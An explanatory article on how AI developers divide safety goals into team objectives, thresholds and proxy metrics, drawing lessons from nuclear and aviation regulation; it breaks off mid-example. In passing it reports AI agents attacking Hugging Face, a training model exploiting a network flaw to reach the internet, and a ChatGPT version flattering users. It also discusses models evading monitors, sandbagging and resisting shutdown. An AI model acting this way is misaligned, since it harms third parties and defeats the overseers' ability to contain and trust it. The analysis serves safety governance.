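# Delegated partial safety objectives and the metrics that drive decisions about them

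## What is a partial safety objective, and which ones do AI developers hand to their teams?

A partial safety objective is a piece of a larger safety goal that an organisation gives to one team. Keeping a nuclear reactor safe is too big a job for one person, so a power station has some people who maintain pumps, others who train operators and others who plan for emergencies. Airlines, oil refineries, hospitals and the sponsors of medical trials divide the work in comparable ways. Each group then has to show that it is doing its part, very often with a number, such as a count of overdue repairs or of infections per thousand patients. Managers come to rely on these numbers when they set budgets, award bonuses and decide whether work can go ahead.

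Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now handle potential harms from their systems in much the same way. They have done so for only a few years, and the worst harms on their lists have not happened yet, so they have little experience to check their metrics against. The arrangement works only if the partial objectives add up to the overall goal and each metric keeps tracking the objective it stands for.

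### One goal, three jobs, three numbers

Suppose a developer wants its next model to cause no serious harm. That is its *overall safety objective*, the outcome it ultimately cares about. The developer cannot observe that outcome before release, and no single team controls everything that affects it, so it divides the work among three teams. One trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Another builds a monitor, a separate program that watches the model at work and raises an alarm when it does something harmful. The third protects the computers that hold the model, so that nobody can steal the model. Each team's job is a *partial safety objective*.

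Every team needs a number, so the developer writes 1,000 dangerous requests and counts how many the model refuses. It stages 200 harmful actions and counts how many set off the alarm. It hires specialists to attempt 20 break-ins and counts how many fail. These counts are *proxy metrics*, measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. In the case of refusals, the developer wants people with bad intentions to get no help from the model, but the count covers only 1,000 requests that its own staff happened to think of.

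If the developer asks the refusals team to go from 960 to 990 by the end of the quarter, or pays a bonus for getting there, 990 is a *target*. If it doesn't allow a model to be released unless the monitor catches at least 190 of the 200 staged actions, 190 is a *threshold*, a value that triggers or blocks a decision. A number can be both. The team that builds the monitor will probably treat its threshold as a target whether or not anyone calls it one, because missing it delays everyone else's release.

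The developer can also use an *outcome measure*, which is closer to what it wants, such as the number of serious misuse cases that outside investigators confirm in the six months after release. Organisations use proxies because outcome data arrive late and may not exist at all for the rarest and gravest harms. An outcome measure is still useful because it is independent of the three counts. If confirmed misuse rises while all three improve, something is wrong with the counts or with the way the developer divided the work.

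The best-known warning about such numbers is Goodhart's law, which most people now quote as saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. That version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In 1979 the American psychologist Donald Campbell published a related claim about social programmes. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it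 should monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably has the better claim to have been first. None of the three stated the law formally, and later writers have extended the term to cover several different mechanisms.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This process pushes up a score that is separate from any target the company sets for its staff. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a fixed scoring procedure. In *red-teaming*, people or other models deliberately try to get round the safeguards. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*,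 lists misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning among the usual techniques. A *system card* is the report on test results and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

Kumari also gives an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of how far a score can differ from its objective. A model that refuses every question about suicide may do very well on a test of refusal rates. But a flat refusal gives a person who is thinking of suicide neither the sympathetic answer nor the directions to human help that they may need.

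### Dividing the goal by hazard

Most published policies divide the goal by the kind of catastrophe a model might help cause. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work address lesser harms. The framework tracks three hazards, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a system that reaches High, and if a system reaches Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

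| Hazard | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting the flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a general goal alone |
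| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or brings a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |

A hazard qualifies for this list only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and the harm must be severe, beyond what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability behind it, so whether a danger gets a threshold depends partly on whether a good measure exists. OpenAI keeps further dangers in a separate group for research, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform on tests and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Some are in this group because the company cannot yet measure them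 rigorously, and others because they would do harm only indirectly, by weakening safeguards.

The Critical level for cybersecurity is one such threshold. A model with access to software tools reaches it if, without human help, it can find "zero-day" flaws (those a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when a person supplies only the broad aim. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI paused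 any work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level.

OpenAI's definition of the Critical level contains no numbers, but the tests for it do. Before release, OpenAI puts every covered model through automated "scalable evaluations", which it says measure proxies for the capability in question. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the level. It can then order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies by outside groups, to check what the automated tests suggest. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better ways to elicit it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some tests can help rule a level out but cannot establish that a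 model has reached it. A high score therefore leads to further investigation, and a low score is informative only if the testers elicited the model's best performance.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges which level the model has reached and whether the safeguards suffice, then recommends a course of action. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

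In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff into existing teams to handle areas such as cyber and biological threats. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that the team still exists. The spokesperson described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same dispute without resolving it. In both accounts, different people handle different hazards. It is unclear whether a central team still works on all the hazards together or whether they are brought together only under the person the leaders report to.

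OpenAI divides the goal a second time in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. This framework covers a wider range of harm, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. It has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The first Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in 2025 because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. The legal framework brings it back as manipulation but sets no capability levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. Most of the levels for loss of control are exploratory.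 OpenAI's two official lists of categories differ because the two documents define the harm to be prevented differently.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, addresses "catastrophic risk", by which the company means existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds and one for AI that replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work in ways that raise the odds of a later catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates research and development.

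In its original policy, Anthropic defined graded safety levels, each with required protections, and promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also declines to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The recommendations call for a "strong argument", rather than a preset score, to show that the risk is under control.

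The threshold for automated research is the most nearly numerical of the four. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It will also treat it as met if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research. The test for such an acceleration is a doubled rate of progress, or as much in one year as one would otherwise see in two. Because this kind of progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic works through an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

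- at the normal rate, effective scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year;
- at double the rate, it grows by 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the change, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration if it continued. Anthropic warns against reading the test as a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the input may not give twice the progress.

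So even this threshold depends on judgement, because someone has to estimate what progress would have been without AI and decide how much of the actual progress to credit to it. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement covers the same danger and requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. The two companies' figures are hard to compare directly, since OpenAI measures the time a new generation of models takes and Anthropic measures aggregate capability. Still, they have set quite different thresholds for the same hazard, despite having access to much the same science.

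Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models together, while system cards come out with individual models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the resulting decisions about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. If the case for going ahead is largely that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already impose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

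Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels" for separate hazards and attaches protective measures to them. Kumari reports that the company combines automated safety evaluations with manual red-teaming by specialist teams, and that its documentation for the Gemini models has separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities. This also divides safety testing, with one set of tests for a model's everyday output and another for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

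### Layers of protection and stages of development

Developers also divide safety work by type of protection, because naming a hazard does not tell an engineer what to build. OpenAI described its version in August 2026, a month after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists three safeguards: monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which aims to make a model less likely to attempt harmful or unauthorised actions; and security, which limits what a model can reach. Each safeguard applies to every hazard, so the leader for biological risk may depend on a monitor that a different team builds and tunes.

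By 18 November the count had risen to four layers. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it wants no single layer to be indispensable, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. It also ties the layers to three stages. During research, it trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with restricted privileges and no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work. During external deployment, outside people and organisations can use them too. Early on, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model gains wider access.

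Internal deployment illustrates why the mix has to change. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a model at that stage may access more of the internet, the Slack messaging service, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A sandbox that blocked all of this would defeat the purpose of internal deployment, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own dispositions and on real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass security or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

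A year earlier, a chart in OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* had set out the stages of a model's development, from design through early training, later training and evaluation before release to monitoring afterwards. The newer scheme defines stages by what the model can reach and who can use it. That suits the events of 2026 better, because a model still in training can already do damage if it gets out.

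Different layers come with different measures:

- For monitoring, OpenAI evaluates "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, as Help Net Security reports. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
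- For containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents from which it means to isolate them.
- For shutdown, it has built a "control room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.
- For alignment, the Preparedness Framework suggests having red-teamers build situations that tempt the model to deceive or cause harm, and checking past use for signs of unexpected failures. It gives no pass mark.

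Most of the hard numbers measure speed of response, the easiest of these things to measure. They are useful, but the 35-second figure covers only the delay after someone gives the order, so it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the problem soon enough to give it. Containment has failed at least once since the July attack. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

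A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The November post is looser than the Preparedness Framework about who makes the decision. OpenAI writes that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so some could be made without ever reaching the group. It adds that oversight comes from the Safety and Security Committee, which it now describes as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

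### Team targets and pay

All of this concerns thresholds. Very little is public about targets, meaning numbers that a particular team must reach, and even less is public about pay. OpenAI's two frameworks and the main text of Anthropic's policy set no numerical goal for any named team and do not mention bonuses or promotion.

A few passages come close. The Preparedness Framework lists possible ways to test its safeguards, including agreed response times for the people who monitor misuse and the time it takes to block a newly discovered "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's refusals. It gives no values for either. The 30-minute alert does have a value, and presumably some team is responsible for it, but there is no public information on which team that is or what happens if it misses the target.

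Anthropic goes further with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says it will openly grade its own progress towards these goals, but it distinguishes them from hard commitments. It hopes that publishing them will advance work that requires cooperation across the company and can conflict with commercial priorities. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. One goal includes its own measure of success, which is that Anthropic's internal red team should become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

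Other goals measure activity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of these by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may well be worth doing, but a company can launch a project or complete a report without making a model any harder to steal or misuse. Anthropic later replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way.

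OpenAI and Anthropic publish the conditions under which they say they would hold a model back, but outsiders cannot find out whether the engineers who build a monitor are paid more when it catches more, or whether their managers are paid more when a release goes out on time. Evidence on how pay affects safety measures therefore has to come from other industries.

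## When do the parts of a safety goal add up to the whole?

Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have divided safety goals for decades, with explicit probabilities for the parts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic and see what has to be true for the parts to add up. The US nuclear regulator works back along a chain of events, from deaths near a plant to damage inside the reactor. Aviation authorities instead started with a total risk of a crash and divided it among the faults that could cause one.

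### From deaths near the plant to damage in the reactor

American law requires nuclear regulation to give the public "adequate protection", and Congress let the regulator decide what that means. For a long time the regulator, now the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did so without stating how much risk it was accepting. It had no way to calculate the risk until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study applied *probabilistic risk assessment* to power reactors. In this method, analysts list the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, estimate how often each would happen and combine the results. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission told the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes what came next in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

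In 1986 the NRC adopted two goals in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and it should not add significantly to society's other risks. To judge whether plants met these goals, the NRC added two *quantitative health objectives*:

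- For an average person within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these limits at 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer. Each limit is a thousandth of the corresponding everyday risk, which is about 5 in 10,000 a year for other accidents and 2 in 1,000 a year for cancer.

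A risk of 5 in 10 million a year is too small to observe, so analysts have to calculate it for each plant by modelling everything from a broken pump to how fast the neighbours leave. In 1996 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the NRC's work, called it impractical to rely only on the health objectives for routine decisions about individual plants. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes from earlier in the chain of events. *Core damage frequency* is how often analysts expect a reactor to lose cooling and suffer severe core damage, and the guideline is once in 10,000 years of operation. *Large early release frequency* is how often they expect a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, and the guideline is once in 100,000 years.

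The NRC's published figures connect like this:

- **From core damage to release.** The NRC also uses a guideline that the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, should fail in no more than one core damage accident in ten. Then 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 a year, the same as the release guideline.
- **From release to prompt death.** The health limit divided by the release guideline is 5/10,000,000 ÷ 1/100,000 = 1/20. A plant at the guideline meets the objective if a large early release gives the average person within a mile no more than a 1 in 20 chance of prompt death.
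- **From core damage to cancer.** In the same way, 2/1,000,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = 1/50. A plant at the guideline meets the objective if a core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer.

NRC staff took the release guideline from existing risk assessments, which indicated that it would be enough to meet the prompt-death objective without being much stricter than necessary. But the chances of 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 depend partly on where people live and how fast they can evacuate, and an engineer who keeps core damage rare controls neither.

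The objectives have not always been consistent with each other. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of one large release in a million years. A year later, the advisory committee recommended two objectives beneath it: a core melt less than once in 10,000 years, and a large release in less than one core melt in ten. A plant that just met both would have a large release about once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the limit allowed. The mismatch arose mainly because the limit was too strict. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and concluded in 1993 that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC gave up on the definition, and in 1997 its staff proposed the present guideline for large *early* releases. A partial objective can therefore also be stricter than the overall goal requires, and in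 this case expert analysts took about seven years to establish by how much.

The NRC has never used these numbers alone to decide whether a plant gets a licence. In 1990 the commissioners judged the uncertainties too large for that and told staff to use the goals mainly to assess the regulations as a whole. But the substitutes do affect decisions about individual plants. Under the approach staff proposed in 1997, the operator of a plant above either guideline should propose only changes that reduce the figure or leave it unchanged.

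### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known number in aircraft certification comes from Concorde. In an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how the British authority arrived at it in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 *catastrophic failure conditions*, meaning failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The rest is division:

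- all severe accidents: 1 in 1,000,000 flight hours;
- the tenth due to systems: 1 in 10,000,000;
- each of 100 catastrophic conditions: 1 in 1,000,000,000.

The authority first wanted manufacturers to show that the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions was below 1 in 10 million, but this proved burdensome and somewhat impractical. Giving each condition an equal share of that limit let the specialists for each system work on their own conditions. It also removed the need to calculate the total, so whether the total stays below the limit now depends on the assumption that there are a hundred such conditions.

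The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the one-in-a-billion target, because data on component failures are imprecise. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, all at that limit, the total would be 300 × 3 in a billion, or 9 in 10 million flight hours. In this extreme case, the rate from systems alone would nearly equal the original accident rate, even though every specialist had met the target.

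The FAA, which adopted the approach in 1982, supplements the number with other rules. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Applicants must also support the calculation with engineering judgement. Meeting the numerical guidelines gives the FAA "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies.

### What has to be on the list

Both calculations require a complete list of parts. Leaving out a hazard lowers the calculated total, which makes a design look safer.

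The nuclear goals have known gaps. The 1983 trial version left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks, though it intended to keep them very low by other means. The final goals cover deaths but not contaminated land. NRC staff noted in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how seriously such contamination can affect a society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore wider changes, but the commissioners chose instead to update their guidance on costs and benefits. As a result, none of these numbers limits how often a plant that meets both health objectives might make farmland unusable.

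Human performance is also hard to quantify. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for a separate objective on how well a plant is run, because existing methods mostly analysed its design. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but did not think anyone could quantify it in the same way. The FAA likewise considers it infeasible, for now, to assign probabilities to flight crew errors.

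How regulators treat the parts they cannot measure matters as much as the gap itself. The FAA could not work out probabilities for emergency evacuations because they can begin in too many ways. It therefore exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rule, which leaves that equipment out of the sum, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

To make the list, aircraft manufacturers carry out a *functional hazard assessment*. They go through everything the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do and ask what would happen if each function failed or malfunctioned. They also have to consider combinations of failures, because several that are minor on their own can be catastrophic together. The FAA accepts separate assessments of separate systems if the connections between them are few, simple and easy to understand. If the connections are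 more complex, it wants an analysis that starts from the whole aircraft. This distinction is close to a general rule for when an organisation can safely divide a goal among teams.

### Three layers that fail together

The aviation total holds even if the hundred conditions are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Independence does matter within each condition, because no single failure may be catastrophic, so engineers usually reach one in a billion by multiplying the chances of separate failures. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 flight hours give 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, provided that nothing makes them fail together.

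A *common cause* is a single fault that makes several parts of a system fail together. The FAA's examples include a lost power supply, a local fire, leaking fluid, a maintenance error and a sensor that feeds several systems. A faulty sensor set off the chain of events in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, so an applicant gets credit for a backup only by showing that it fails independently of the main system.

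A simple calculation shows why the agency is so strict. Suppose three layers of protection each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each layer also fails by itself about 0.9% of the time. The probability that all three fail is then about

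0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001 + 0.0000007,

or once in a thousand. The shared cause makes joint failure a thousand times as frequent, and smaller overlaps still do a great deal of damage:

| Share of each layer's failures that come from the common cause | All three layers fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| All | 100 |

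Each layer works 99% of the time in every row. If a separate team is responsible for each layer and reports its success rate, the three reports will be the same whether the whole arrangement fails once in a million times or once in a hundred. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, halving the failures unique to each layer leaves the overall failure rate at about one in a thousand, and so does adding a fourth layer with the same weakness. Halving the shared failures halves the overall rate, but their cause may not be any team's responsibility.

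Testing all the layers together would reveal the problem, but it takes many attempts. If the layers fail together once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure. Confirming a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million attempts without a failure, so engineers prefer to multiply the layers' separate failure rates.

The NRC's step from core damage to release handles dependence better than plain multiplication because the one in ten for the containment is a conditional probability, the chance that it fails *given* that the core is already damaged. A proper estimate includes accidents, such as a severe earthquake, in which the same event damages both the core and the containment. The advisory committee considered such cases in 1980, when it proposed separate limits on core melts and releases. It argued that earthquakes,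 sabotage and other multiple failures made it hard to show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than once in 10,000 years, so a plant also needed protection if one occurred. In a 2007 feasibility study, the NRC defined this approach, called *defence in depth*, as the use of successive measures, including safety margins, to deal with uncertainty.

### When the substitute stops standing for the outcome

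Even a complete list of independent parts is not enough if the substitute measure no longer tracks the harm. Analysts can use core damage frequency to estimate deaths because, in the reactors they have studied, a roughly known proportion of core damage events lead to a release, and a roughly known proportion of releases lead to deaths. Those proportions can differ in other types of reactor. The NRC recognised this in 1990, when it allowed the lower-level objectives to differ between classes of reactor but kept the large-release limit common to all.

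This problem now matters in practice because companies want to license new kinds of reactor. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required every applicant under it to demonstrate compliance with the health objectives themselves. The commissioners rejected that requirement. Commissioner Wright proposed that applicants choose and justify their own measure of risk, which could be the health objectives, the existing substitutes or something new. This lets designers of unfamiliar reactors use a measure that fits their technology, but the regulator has to check a new link between measure and outcome each time, with little operating experience to go on. White supports using such a measure but thinks it can assure adequate protection only alongside other requirements, such as dose limits.

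### How much of this holds for AI models?

OpenAI accepts that safety cases for its models cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the particular context in which a system will be used. An aircraft manufacturer can describe that context quite precisely, because the flight manual sets out the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. But the context of a general-purpose model includes whatever its users ask of it.

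For the same reason, completeness is harder to establish. A functional hazard assessment starts from functions that designers meant to build, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. OpenAI also leaves some known dangers off its main list, partly because it lacks a good way to measure them. The FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment is a better precedent. A developer that cannot measure a danger can still require a specific protection against it, and the lack of a measurement is a reason to do so.

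Independence looks weakest of all. OpenAI's layers can back one another up only if they fail separately, and several of them face the same model. A more capable model may be better both at escaping a sandbox and at hiding its actions from a monitor. If the monitor is a language model with similar training, it may share the blind spots of the model it watches. If it relies on the model's written reasoning, a model that has learned to mislead people can defeat alignment training and monitoring at once. Failures probably overlap less between layers of different kinds. A blocked network connection, for example, works regardless of what the model is disposed to do. We would need experiments that test the same attempts against all the layers, not just reasoning about the architecture, to learn whether the overlap is a tenth or a hundredth.

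Unlike a cracked pipe in a power station, a person who wants to misuse a model looks for weak points, trying one approach after another until something gets through every layer of protection. A misaligned model could do the same. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it could not measure the risk. Deliberate misuse is one of the main hazards for AI developers, so a method that works well for accidental failures leaves out much of what they most need to cover.

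The connection between substitute and outcome has the least evidence. The British authority worked down from an observed accident rate. AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes on their lists, and their thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, not how often harm should occur. There is therefore no known way to convert a refusal score of 99% into expected deaths or damage. Even if someone found a conversion for one model, a successor with different abilities might need a new one, as a new class of reactor does.

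### The case for dividing anyway

The nuclear advisory committee addressed a version of this objection in 1987. It accepted that the data varied, that analysts understood some of the physics poorly and that their work would inevitably be incomplete. It still thought that regulators and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and risk assessments than without them. A two-year trial of the 1983 goals gave the NRC some support for this view. Staff compared a few past decisions with what the goals would have suggested, and the two generally agreed, although the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. This agreement is modest evidence, since the past decisions could have been wrong in the same way.

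The argument carries over to AI in part. Somebody has to secure the computers and somebody has to build the monitor, and a rough division at least shows which jobs nobody is doing. It can also help a developer decide where the next engineer would be most useful. It can't support a claim that the remaining risk is below some small figure, because that claim depends on all the conditions that are in doubt. The NRC also added its numbers to detailed design and operating rules that every plant already had to follow. AI developers have far fewer such rules to back up their thresholds, so errors in the division matter more.

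The committee made its view conditional on the NRC leaving enough margin in its rules to allow for the limits of the analysis. Aviation has a form of margin that needs no probabilities. Designers must assume that any single component fails during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. An AI developer could apply the same test before a release by assuming that the monitor misses everything, or that the model's training has failed, and asking whether the remaining layers would still prevent serious harm. OpenAI's aim of having no indispensable layer is similar, but to pass the FAA's version of the test, the company would also have to show that whatever defeated the first layer would leave the others working.

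## How does one measure come to decide what an organisation does?

One number often determines a decision, although in principle the numbers that teams report are evidence for managers to weigh with everything else they know. This can happen when the organisation makes the number a release threshold, when staff pass it up the hierarchy without mentioning the doubts about it, or when managers tie pay and promotion to it. People may also come to treat the measure as the goal out of habit, which accounting researchers call *surrogation*.

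These four routes usually overlap. Pay, summaries and habit all played a part at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Thresholds mattered more in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, although some of the company's testers had felt uneasy about it.

### Thresholds and summaries

One clear advantage of a threshold is that people can set it months before a release, when they don't yet know what the consequences of missing it would be. They can therefore choose it more calmly than they could the night before the launch. But a threshold also turns an uncertain quantity into a yes or a no. If the monitor really does catch 95% of actions like the staged ones, it will still miss the threshold of 190 out of 200 on about four tests in ten, because of luck in which actions are chosen. A somewhat worse monitor will sometimes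 pass, especially if its team can keep retesting.

Setting thresholds for some measures also reduces the influence of measures without them. A worrying result with no pass mark can't stop a release by itself. Somebody has to argue for acting on it, usually against colleagues who can point to passes on other measures.

Doubts get lost less noticeably when results are summarised. Suppose the monitor catches 191 of the 200 test actions. The engineer who ran the test knows that eight of the nine misses involved the same trick, which appeared only ten times in the test. Her team leader writes "191 of 200, threshold met". The head of safety ticks off the monitor in a list of safeguards, and the chief executive sees a page of ticks. Nobody has lied, and a chief executive with dozens of safeguards can't read every test log. But the person who decides on the release never learns that the monitor missed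 four out of five attempts using that trick.

### Paying for one task out of two

Pay affects people who never see a release decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the classic economic account of how pay can go wrong. The theory of the time implied that employers should pay for results far more often than they do. They argued that many employees earn a fixed wage instead because most jobs contain several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

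In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. The burden of the work depends only on the total hours, and the worker is content to work a normal day without a bonus.

Suppose an engineer has ten hours. She uses t₁ of them to repair known faults, which her employer counts, and t₂ to look for unknown faults, which it cannot count. Let the value of her work to the employer be √(t₁ × t₂), so neither task is worth anything without the other.

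| Hours repairing (t₁) | Hours searching (t₂) | Value to the employer | Bonus, at 1 per hour of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
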